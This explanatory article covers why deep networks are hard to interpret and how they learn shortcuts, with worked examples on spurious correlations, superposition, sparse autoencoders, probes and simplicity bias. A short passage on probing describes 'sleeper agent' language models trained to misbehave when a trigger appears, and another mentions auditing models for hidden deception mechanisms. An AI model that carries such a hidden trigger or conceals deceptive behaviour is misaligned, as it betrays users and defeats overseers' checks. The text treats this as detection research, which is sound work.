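# Why deep neural networks are hard to explain, and how to find the learned shortcuts that make them fail

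## What is a black box, and what is a learned shortcut?

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cow", through a long series of simple calculations. Its programmers write a procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the network until its outputs fit a large set of examples, but they don't write the rule that connects input to output. Networks made this way read medical scans, sort wildlife photographs, and write text and computer code. They are hard to explain, and some get right answers by relying on patterns that no longer hold when the surroundings change.

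### Layers, weights and average error

The calculations are arranged in layers, and a network with many layers is called "deep". Each layer contains many units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear step to the total. One common step replaces any negative total with zero. For example, if a unit has weights 2 and −1 and a constant of zero, inputs of 3 and 4 give a total of 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2, and the unit passes on 2. Inputs of 1 and 4 give a total of −2, so it passes on 0. The next layer takes these results as its inputs. Without the nonlinear step, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum of the pixels, which would be poor at detecting cows because they can appear at any size and anywhere in the image.

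Training sets the weights. They usually start out random, so the first outputs are worthless. A formula called the loss function measures how far each output lies from the correct label, and the training procedure works out which way to nudge every weight so that the loss falls a little. Then it does so again, many thousands of times. The standard goal, as Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, set it out, is to find the weights θ with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

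L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its label and ℓ the loss on that one example. Every example counts equally. The formula has no term for how the network should reach the label, so a rule that predicts "cow" from the animal's outline and a rule that predicts it from the grass score equally well if their errors are the same.

Developers therefore choose the architecture (the arrangement of layers), the broad type of data and the training algorithm, but not the rule that emerges from them. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, describes such systems as "grown more than they are built", a phrase he borrows from his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah. Bengio, Clare and colleagues similarly write in the second *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that the reasons general-purpose models behave in certain ways are "often difficult to predict, even for developers"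 (quoted in Computer Weekly).

### Complicated black boxes and secret ones

A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) pointed out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a model may be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to understand, or because it is proprietary, meaning that its owner keeps it secret.

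A model can be a black box because it is secret or because it is too complicated to understand. Anyone can download a deep network with published weights, see what inputs it takes and run it as often as they like, and still have no idea why it called a picture a cow. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again, has the opposite problem. Rudin cites evidence that its formula is not complicated, but outsiders may not even be able to query it. Publishing the formula would let outsiders understand COMPAS, but publishing weights does much less to explain a deep network. Secrecy can also encourage complexity, because a rival could easily reverse-engineer a very simple secret formula, which gives the owner a reason to complicate it. A large language model that a company sells access to without releasing the weights is a black box for both reasons.

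One of two broad responses to a complicated black box is to build an interpretable model instead, with constraints that let people follow how it reaches each output. Rudin gives no all-purpose definition of such a model, because the useful constraint depends on the field. For tables of data, it is often sparsity, which means using only a few variables. She also describes a spectrum, from models whose variables people can grasp all at once to models with one light constraint, such as requiring that the predicted risk never falls as a certain measurement rises.

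The other response is to keep the black box and produce a post hoc explanation, an account of its behaviour that a separate method generates after training. Such an account is faithful if it matches what the model computes. Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions because post hoc explanations are so often unfaithful.

### Cows and camels

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration of what can go wrong inside a black box. In this thought experiment, someone trains a network to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The network then fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has learned to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel".

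The beach half of the story has a basis in fact. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. For a cow in an alpine pasture its top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" and no animal of any kind. That is a handful of pictures and proves little about how often such things happen, but the error has not gone away, and it also runs in the other direction. In *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), an unmodified model that takes both pictures and text reported absent objects in 56 to 65% of test images that kept the telltale surroundings and left the object out. (The researchers built those images to provoke the error, so this is not an everyday failure rate.)

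Suppose there are 500 photographs of cows, 475 on grass and 25 on sand, and 500 of camels, 475 on sand and 25 on grass. A rule could ignore the animal and answer "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. The table shows how well this rule does on these photographs and on a second set in which each animal appears equally often on each background.

| Group | Original set | Rule correct | Balanced set | Rule correct |
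|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 475 | 475 | 250 | 250 |
| Cow on sand | 25 | 0 | 250 | 0 |
| Camel on sand | 475 | 475 | 250 | 250 |
| Camel on grass | 25 | 0 | 250 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 1,000 | 500 (50%) |

The rule scores 95% on the original photographs and 50%, the same as chance, on the balanced ones. It gets every cow on sand wrong in both sets.

This example illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The animal's shape and the background are both cues, properties of the input that a model can use as evidence. The link between grass and "cow" is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data but not in general. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when people do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. The change from the original photographs to the balanced ones is a distribution shift, a difference between the data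 a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Robustness is the ability to stay accurate through changes that should not matter. The background rule is not robust to changes in background, because its accuracy is the share of photographs in which the background matches the animal.

A model that identifies cows by the grass around them has learned a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the spurious correlation, which is in the data, from the shortcut, which is in the model. Even if most cows in a dataset stand on grass, a model trained on it can still recognize them by shape. The paper also notes that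 whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. Grass is the right cue for someone who wants to sort the photographs by habitat.

The same example shows how a post hoc explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still be wrong about its reasons. Suppose a second model identifies every animal correctly by its shape. On the original photographs, it agrees with the background rule 950 times out of 1,000. If someone used it to explain the background rule's outputs ("the system labels this a cow because it detects the outline of a cow"), their predictions would be right 95% of the time, but the reason they gave would always be wrong. Rudin points out that, in general, an explanation model can perform almost identically to a black box while using completely different features.

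### Why an ordinary test does not reveal it

Developers normally test a model on examples chosen at random from their data and held back from training. Because the choice is random, about 95% of the test photographs have matching backgrounds, as in the training set, so the background rule scores about 95% on both. Suppose another rule classifies by shape and is wrong on 8% of the photographs in every group. It scores 92%, so a developer who compares the two test scores will pick the background rule, even though it fails on every cow on sand.

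In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. A network can solve this task in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also work on new pictures laid out the same way. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network did no better than guessing, which showed that it had learned to use position.

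Shuffling also removes evidence. If 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on pasture and 90% in another, the difference suggests that pasture is not part of what makes an animal a cow. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that pooling and shuffling the two collections destroys this evidence. Keeping the collections separate helps only if they differ enough. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turns the cows and camels into a simulation with three environments, where the background matches the animal 95, 97 and 99% of the time, so a rule that used only the background would be very accurate in all three.

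Camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes, show how large the hidden gap can be in practice. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on images from ten locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19.06% of images taken at those locations on other days and 41.04% of images from nine new locations, although the overall mix of species was similar. Backgrounds probably account for only part of the gap. When the researchers cropped every image to a box around the animal, both error rates dropped, but the rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at the original ones (19.56% against 8.14%). Lighting and camera angle also differ between sites.

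Testing at the training sites is still common, and it is not always careless. In *Democratising Camera Trap AI*, Fergus, Stephens and colleagues (2026) released a detector for British mammals and birds with a precision of 0.988, so almost 99% of its detections were correct. They measured this on images from the same pool of sites and cameras as the training images. They warn readers about this and leave testing at entirely new sites to future work.

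### Worst-group accuracy, and a horse

One remedy is to report worst-group accuracy instead. This means splitting the test set into one group for each combination of label and cue, computing the accuracy in each group, and reporting the lowest, which is 0% in the example. Two labels and two backgrounds give four groups, and adding a second two-valued cue gives eight.

Sagawa and colleagues measured accuracy on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds of land or water, and grouped the images by bird type and background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. A standard network trained until it fitted the training set perfectly had an average test accuracy of 97.3%, but 60.0% in the worst group. When they stopped training early, the average fell slightly, to 93.8%, while accuracy in the worst group fell to 6.7%.

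Recent models can also score alike on a standard test but very differently on images with misleading surroundings. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that match images to text. Three of them scored between 83.0 and 85.0% on ImageNet, the usual test of image recognition. UrbanCars is a set of composite pictures in which both the scene and a nearby object can mislead about the type of car. On its worst group, the same three models scored 31.2, 73.6 and 86.4%. ImageNet and UrbanCars are different tests, so this comparison is looser than the one for Waterbirds. The 31.2% score is well below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Misleading surroundings could cause that, but so could a general lean towards one of the answers.

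Worst-group accuracy can reveal a shortcut only if someone has already thought of the cue and labelled the test images for it. An unnoticed cue caused the same difficulty in the early 1900s, when a German horse named Hans appeared to do arithmetic in front of audiences. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to involuntary movements that questioners didn't know they were making. When Hans could not see the questioner's face, he stopped answering. Steinmann and colleagues note that "Clever Hans behaviour" is now one of several terms for a machine-learning model's reliance on a shortcut.

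Pfungst could cover one suspected cue and watch what happened. A photograph contains thousands of possible cues for a network to use, many of which no person would think to test. This raises the questions of whether people can find out what a network relies on, and whether they should use the network when they can't.

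## Why can't a network's reasoning be read from its weights?

Anyone with a copy of a network can look up every weight and calculate, for any photograph, the number that each unit passes on. But nothing in the file of weights marks which numbers concern the animal and which concern the grass, or where in the network to find a rule such as "grass means cow". *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) states that complete knowledge of a network's low-level components still leaves its behaviour opaque.

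Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's weights and activity to try to find a simpler algorithm that people can follow. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides such an explanation into the algorithm and its location in the network. An explanation can predict the network's outputs and still be wrong, as the story about the cow's outline showed. Gauderis and colleagues therefore want an explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's own.

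### One unit, several meanings

The simplest way to explain a network would be to label each unit with what it responds to, and this sometimes works. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that many units in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, clearly respond to one thing, such as a curve. Other units are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Units with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

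Suppose, for example, that a layer has two units and carries two facts about a photograph: how cow-like the shape is (s) and how much grass there is (g). Unit A holds s + g and unit B holds s − g. Both units respond to both facts, so neither has a plain meaning. The next layer can still recover each fact exactly, because (A + B)/2 = s and (A − B)/2 = g.

The same trick works on a larger scale. Elhage and colleagues point out that in a layer with no nonlinear step, one can multiply the activity by almost any matrix and multiply the following weights by its inverse. The model then behaves identically, but the numbers inside it are completely different, so a single number in such a layer means little by itself. A nonlinear step that acts on each unit separately encourages features to line up with individual units but doesn't guarantee it.

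So researchers often look for directions instead of units. A direction is a fixed pattern of activity across a layer. In the example, shape is the direction (1, 1), because more of it raises both units equally, and grass is (1, −1), because more of it raises A and lowers B. These directions are perpendicular, so someone who found them could separate the two facts perfectly. Perfect separation is no longer possible when a layer carries more internal features than it has units.

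### Three internal features in two dimensions

Superposition is the storage of more internal features than a layer has dimensions. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, so three features must overlap. The most even arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The inner product of the layer's activity with a feature's direction measures how active that feature is. It is calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Each direction has an inner product of 1 with itself and −1/2 with each of the others. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, features 2 and 3 each get a reading of −1/2 although neither is present. This false signal is called interference.

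| Active features | Layer's activity | Readings for features 1, 2, 3 | Readings with negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, setting negative readings to zero removes the interference. When two are active, the right pair still shows up in the readings, but at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel, and the layer looks the same as when none are.

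How well this works depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each of the three is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more are then active together on about 0.03% of inputs, or roughly one in a hundred of the inputs on which any feature is active. Errors that rare add little to the average loss, and the layer represents three features instead of two. If each feature were active half the time, two or more would be active together on 50% of inputs, and the arrangement would be close to useless.

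Elhage and colleagues observed this trade-off in small networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) writes their model as

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where x lists the feature values, the columns of W are the directions, WᵀW is the table of inner products, b is a list of constants and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The researchers gave the network five features of differing importance and two dimensions. When the features were usually active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs that pointed opposite ways. At 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are only 72 degrees apart, so their interference is positive and removing negative readings is not enough. A constant below zero can suppress these small false readings, but it also shrinks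 the true ones.

Larger layers have room for far more features, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but recovering those features is difficult. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a single linear readout needs a layer whose width grows almost with the square of the number of features active together. A procedure that searches for a combination with few active features needs a width only roughly proportional to that number. A feature can therefore be recoverable in principle even when a linear readout mixes it with others.

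Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition only in toy networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". Units with mixed meanings are weak evidence for it because they can also appear when features do not outnumber units, as in the two-unit example above and in work that Barez and colleagues cite.

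### How a sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition

If a few features out of a very large set produce each pattern of activity, it may be possible to work backwards from many patterns to the set. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that attempts this. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the original network on a large body of text or images, and record one layer's activity, h, each time.
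2. Multiply h by a matrix, add constants and set negative results to zero. This gives z, a list much longer than h, with one number for each entry in a "dictionary" of possible features.
3. Rebuild the activity as ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ, where dⱼ is the direction that belongs to entry j. (A constant term is left out here.)
4. Adjust the matrix, the constants and the directions to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|). The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activity. The second penalizes the use of many entries, and λ sets the balance between them.
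5. Collect the inputs that activate each entry most strongly, and have a person or a language model describe what they have in common.

The penalty separates overlapping features. In the triangle, the activity (1, 0) equals both w₁ and 2w₁ + w₂ + w₃. The penalty is 1 for the first and 4 for the second, so training favours the first, which has only one active feature. Some designs replace the penalty with a hard limit and keep only the k largest entries.

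Real dictionaries are large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained theirs on a layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. The layer has 2,304 dimensions and the dictionary has 73,728 entries, of which 80 to 320 are active at a time.

There is evidence that this method recovers meaningful structure. Barez and colleagues report that many entries have much clearer meanings than single units do, that researchers have extracted millions of entries from large models, and that changing some of them changes the model's behaviour as expected. Researchers have also compared models before and after further training to find entries that became more active, then intervened on those entries to identify which were responsible for misaligned behaviour.

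### Unstable dictionaries and random baselines

Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. Common features with clear meanings tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a great deal. This suggests that the dictionary an autoencoder learns isn't simply a list of the network's own features, since that list should be the same each time.

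Entries can also have gaps that their descriptions don't reveal. An entry for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a more specific entry for that word includes part of its direction. The entries also depend on the choice of training data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "refusal" feature that researchers had identified from a model's activity on chat conversations, but that failed to carry over when they gave the same model ordinary web text.

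Nobody has a correct list of a real network's features to check against, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data whose features they knew. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, combined about 20 at a time. When all features were equally common, one of four leading designs recovered 99.9% of them, which shows that the idea can work. The other three recovered almost none, although they still accounted for about 67% of the variance in the data. In a more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, the best design recovered 43% and the rest 7 to 9%, with about 71% of the variance explained. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent, so this method may miss an unusual cue.

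The researchers then returned to real language models and compared trained autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed or restricted part of the dictionary at random values. Their headline results were close:

| Test | Fully trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of the entries' descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a named concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
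| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The "random" baseline that scored 0.79 on reconstruction was partly trained. Each direction could move during training as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more, which allows a turn of up to 37 degrees and leaves a fair amount of room to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, so training clearly contributes to both. But on detecting a named concept, completely fixed random directions could match the trained ones, at 0.70 each in one setting. With tens of thousands of entries to choose from, some will match a given concept by luck.

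Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment on sparse autoencoders, and that seems right to me.

 A good score on any of these tests is weak evidence that a particular entry is a feature the network uses.

### Many explanations for one small network

Part of this instability is mathematical. Barez and colleagues explain that a dictionary method can recover a unique set of features if their directions are close enough to perpendicular. When directions overlap a lot, as they probably do in large language models, different combinations of them can produce the same activity.

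Méloux and colleagues found that even a tiny network can have a huge number of explanations. They trained one with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which takes two yes/no inputs and answers yes if exactly one of them is yes. People can write this rule in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". These versions produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps, so it makes sense to ask which one the network uses.

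The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and the researchers found 85 sub-networks that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each one, they looked for ways to interpret its units as logical steps (such as AND and OR) consistent with their activity, and found about 536 on average, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might be running. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in both the algorithm and the network and checked that the outputs changed in the same way. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, in 159 placements altogether, but most of the explanations they found contradict one another.

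Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with sub-networks, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks. The problem may be milder in large ones, but they argue that someone would have to show why it should go away.

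How much this matters is also debatable. An engineer may not care which explanation is true if they all predict the same behaviour and support the same repairs. But the choice matters when explanations agree on the available data and disagree elsewhere. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A unit that is active for "doctor" is then also active for "male", so researchers can't use that data to tell which one it represents. The model infers gender from profession under only one of these readings. Similarly, if every cow in the data stands on grass, an internal feature labelled "cow" may be a grass feature.

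Researchers who carefully studied real mechanisms have had similar difficulties. Barez and colleagues describe three teams' attempts to explain the algorithm that small networks learn for a type of algebra problem. The second team argued that the first team's explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and the third showed that both were incomplete.

### Checking an explanation can be intractable

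One way to explain a network's output is to identify part of the input that is enough to produce it, such as the pixels that make the network answer "cow". A set of input values is called a sufficient reason for an output if the output stays the same whatever values the other inputs take.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves how hard it is to check whether certain inputs settle a model's answer whatever the other inputs are, when all inputs are yes/no values. For a single weighted sum with a cut-off, the check takes polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The check sets each of the other inputs to the value that pushes the total furthest towards the opposite answer, then tests whether the answer changes. Decision trees are also easy to check. For networks with several layers, the problem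 is co-NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method can solve every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

A network's reasoning can't be read from its weights because a multilayer network can imitate any logical circuit. *Hard to Explain* (2024) relies on the fact that a computer can quickly convert any such circuit into a network. Once a logical formula has been converted, asking whether the empty set of inputs is a sufficient reason for the answer "yes" means asking whether the formula is true in every possible case, which is a standard hard problem. Trying every case soon becomes impractical, since 30 free inputs already allow more than a billion combinations.

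*Hard to Explain* shows that the worst-case difficulty remains even when the explanation only has to hold for inputs that resemble the training data, and not for the nonsense images that make up most of those combinations. Both results concern the worst case, and a particular trained network may be much easier to check. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, and it is harder still for multilayer networks, assuming that the standard complexity classes are distinct.

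### Information that a network holds but does not use

It takes less work to test whether a layer contains a particular piece of information. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as the presence of grass, from a layer's activity. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the layer contains that information in a form the probe can extract, but the network may not use it.

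Suppose two networks each have a last hidden layer that holds the numbers s for cow shape and g for grass. The first network bases its answer on s alone, and the second on g alone. A probe for grass would be perfectly accurate on both, so a developer who treated that accuracy as proof of a shortcut would reject the sound first network along with the faulty second one.

A probe can also mislead by picking up a different property that correlates with its target. For example, a probe for part of speech may detect word frequency, because common words tend to be certain parts of speech. A sufficiently complex probe may also learn the task itself rather than reveal what the network represents. To guard against this, researchers train a similar probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the original probe's. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues,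 2026) cites the gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses as one reason to build readable networks from the start.

To find out whether information matters, researchers have to intervene. If w is the direction that a probe has found, they can remove it from the activity h:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If the network's answers then change, it probably used the information. In the imaginary pair above, erasing g would severely degrade the second network's answers without changing the first's.

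Superposition makes the results of this test harder to interpret. In the triangle, suppose only feature 1 is active, so that h = (1, 0). Removing the direction of feature 2, which is inactive, changes h to (3/4, √3/4) and lowers the reading for feature 1 from 1 to 3/4. A change in the output may therefore be a side effect of altering other features. If the output doesn't change, that isn't conclusive either, because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

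A probe is enough for some purposes, such as raising an alarm, which only requires the relevant information to be present in the network. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on "sleeper agent" language models, which researchers had deliberately trained to behave badly when a trigger appeared in the input. Simple probes separated triggered from ordinary inputs with a score above 99%, on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

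### How far internal analysis has come

The survey by Barez and colleagues includes some solid partial successes. One is the explanation of the induction head, a component of many language models that helps to continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "A B C" and later "A B", the induction head uses what followed the earlier B to raise the probability of C. Researchers can state what it does, find it in a model and test it by intervention.

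Explaining a whole model is much further off. One of the most ambitious methods replaces certain layers throughout a language model with sparse, more readable substitutes. In an 18-layer model, the modified version's most likely next word matched the original's on only about 50% of prompts. Researchers can make it match the original exactly on a single prompt, but only by copying some of the original's internal calculations and adding corrections for the remaining errors. The method also requires a lot of computing. Training the substitutes took about 3,800 hours on high-end chips for a model with 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

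Access to a network's internals also doesn't always help in practice. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 test in which AI agents tried to predict how a model would behave in altered situations. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than agents that saw only transcripts.

These limits matter most for claims that something is absent. Researchers can show that a network uses grass as a cue by finding a grass feature, suppressing it and watching the answers change, even if they understand little else about the network. To show that it has no shortcuts, they would need to account for everything that affects its answers. Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports finding no mechanism for deception, though one could be in the other 70%. They recommend that such reports state how much of the model the analysis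 covered.

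## Why do networks learn shortcuts?

A network trained on the 1,000 photographs of cows and camels could learn to recognise the animals by shape, but it may well rely on the grass instead. Networks learn shortcuts partly because several rules fit the data, and partly because ordinary training tends to favour whichever cue is easiest to learn.

### Many rules fit the same data

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that score equally well on held-out data. Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.4 and D = 5. A forecaster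 can't tell such pairs of values apart using early case counts, but the peaks predicted from each pair can differ by orders of magnitude.

The same happens with image classifiers. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines chance events in training, such as the starting weights. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that starts from weights already trained on a huge image collection. The table gives each group's mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

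| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies scored nearly the same on ordinary images, but the ResNet-50 copies' scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images. A copy's score on ordinary images barely predicted its score on pixelated ones.

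Sometimes a network learns a shortcut because it is more accurate on the training data, as the background rule was (95%, against 92% for the shape rule). Every well-trained copy of the network should then have the same fault. If copies trained the same way have different faults, the training data can't have determined which rule they learned. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences when they trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. The copies were about equally accurate, but some relied much more than others on gender stereotypes (for example, by rating "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking"). The correlation between a copy's gender associations for professions and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

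Random seeds only partly explain which features a network learns. If the outcome were purely random, some networks would learn shape and others background, with no overall tendency towards the shortcut.

### Why the background is learned first

A very small model shows one reason networks lean toward shortcuts. The label y is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The background cue is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and it matches the label 95% of the time. The shape cue is +0.1 for a cow's outline and −0.1 for a camel's, and its sign always matches the label. Its small magnitude represents a signal that is faint or hard to extract.

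Logistic regression multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the results to get a score, s. Its loss on one photograph is log(1 + e^(−ys)). The gradient, which measures how the average loss changes as the weight on cue j increases, is

−E[y · xⱼ · p]

where E means the average over all photographs, xⱼ is the value of the cue, and p = 1/(1 + e^(ys)) is the probability the model gives to the wrong answer. When both weights are zero, p is ½ for every photograph and the gradient is −½E[y · xⱼ]. Its magnitude is ½ × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45 for background and ½ × 0.1 = 0.05 for shape.

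Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so the weight on background at first grows nine times faster than the weight on shape. After one step, the model's answers already follow the background. This happens because the shape cue is small. If its size were 1, the weight on shape would have a gradient of 0.5 and would grow slightly faster than the weight on background.

The model then learns shape more slowly because the shortcut already works. Suppose the weight on background has grown to about 2.9 while the weight on shape is still close to zero. The model gives a probability of 0.95 to whichever animal usually appears against that background. It therefore gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.05 on the 950 photographs with matching backgrounds and 0.95 on the other 50, which averages 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. The gradient for shape is a tenth of that, 0.0095,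 or about a fifth of what it was at the start. Half of this gradient comes from the 50 photographs whose backgrounds don't match.

Shape eventually outweighs the background in this example, because it always predicts the label correctly and its weight keeps growing. But with a step size of 1, the model needs roughly 2,400 steps to classify cows on sand correctly. If training stopped sooner, the model would have 95% accuracy but misclassify every cow on sand. Similarly, stopping the standard Waterbirds network's training early made its worst-group accuracy much lower.

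This model is much simpler than a deep network. It receives both cues as ready-made numbers, whereas a deep network has to learn to detect them. It can draw only a straight boundary between the classes, and it can't memorise individual photographs.

### Simplicity bias

A deep network may never come to rely on the better cue. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) measures a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from it. The boundary needs one piece if every cow has a value above zero and every camel a value below, but four if the values fall into five alternating strips (cow, camel, cow, camel, cow).

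In one experiment, each image joined a handwritten digit to a small colour photograph. Every image in one class showed a zero and a car, and every image in the other showed a one and a truck. Four types of network reached 100% accuracy. Their performance fell to chance when the researchers replaced the digits at random, but did not change when they replaced the photographs at random. The networks had relied on the digits alone, even though a network trained only on the photographs was 95.4% accurate.

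Ignoring the photographs did no harm as long as the digits were always right. In a more worrying experiment, the simple cue was right only 95% of the time, while several complex cues were each right 100% of the time. Small networks still relied only on the simple cue and scored about 95% on new data. When trained without it, they learned the complex cues and scored 100%. More training would probably not have helped, because the networks already fitted 98 to 99.9% of their training examples, apparently by memorising exceptions to the simple rule. Shah and colleagues also tried combining several networks and training on deliberately altered inputs, but neither removed the dependence on simple cues.

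These datasets are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier work relied on such data because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. The bias looks less extreme with more natural images. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, trained a network on a version of Waterbirds where the background always matched the bird. On test images with the wrong background, it still got 34% of landbirds and 22% of waterbirds right, whereas a network that used only the background would have got none right. The network may have learned something about birds from its earlier training on ImageNet.

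### Memorising the exceptions

A network is overparameterised if it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data perfectly. Such a network can use a shortcut for most examples and memorise the rest. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) argues that large networks tend towards the rule that leaves the fewest examples to memorise. In the cow and camel data, the background rule leaves 50 of the 1,000 photographs to memorise and a shape rule that is wrong on 8% of them leaves 80, so a large network would tend towards the background rule.

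They tested this on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare. They weighted the training examples so that each group counted equally, which should discourage a shortcut. On CelebA, where the networks had to identify blond hair, the smallest network had an error rate of 25.6% on the group it did worst on. The largest networks had worst-group errors above 60%, even though their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while the best model large enough to fit every training example had one of 42.4%. In a simulation, larger models no longer did worse when the groups were equally common.

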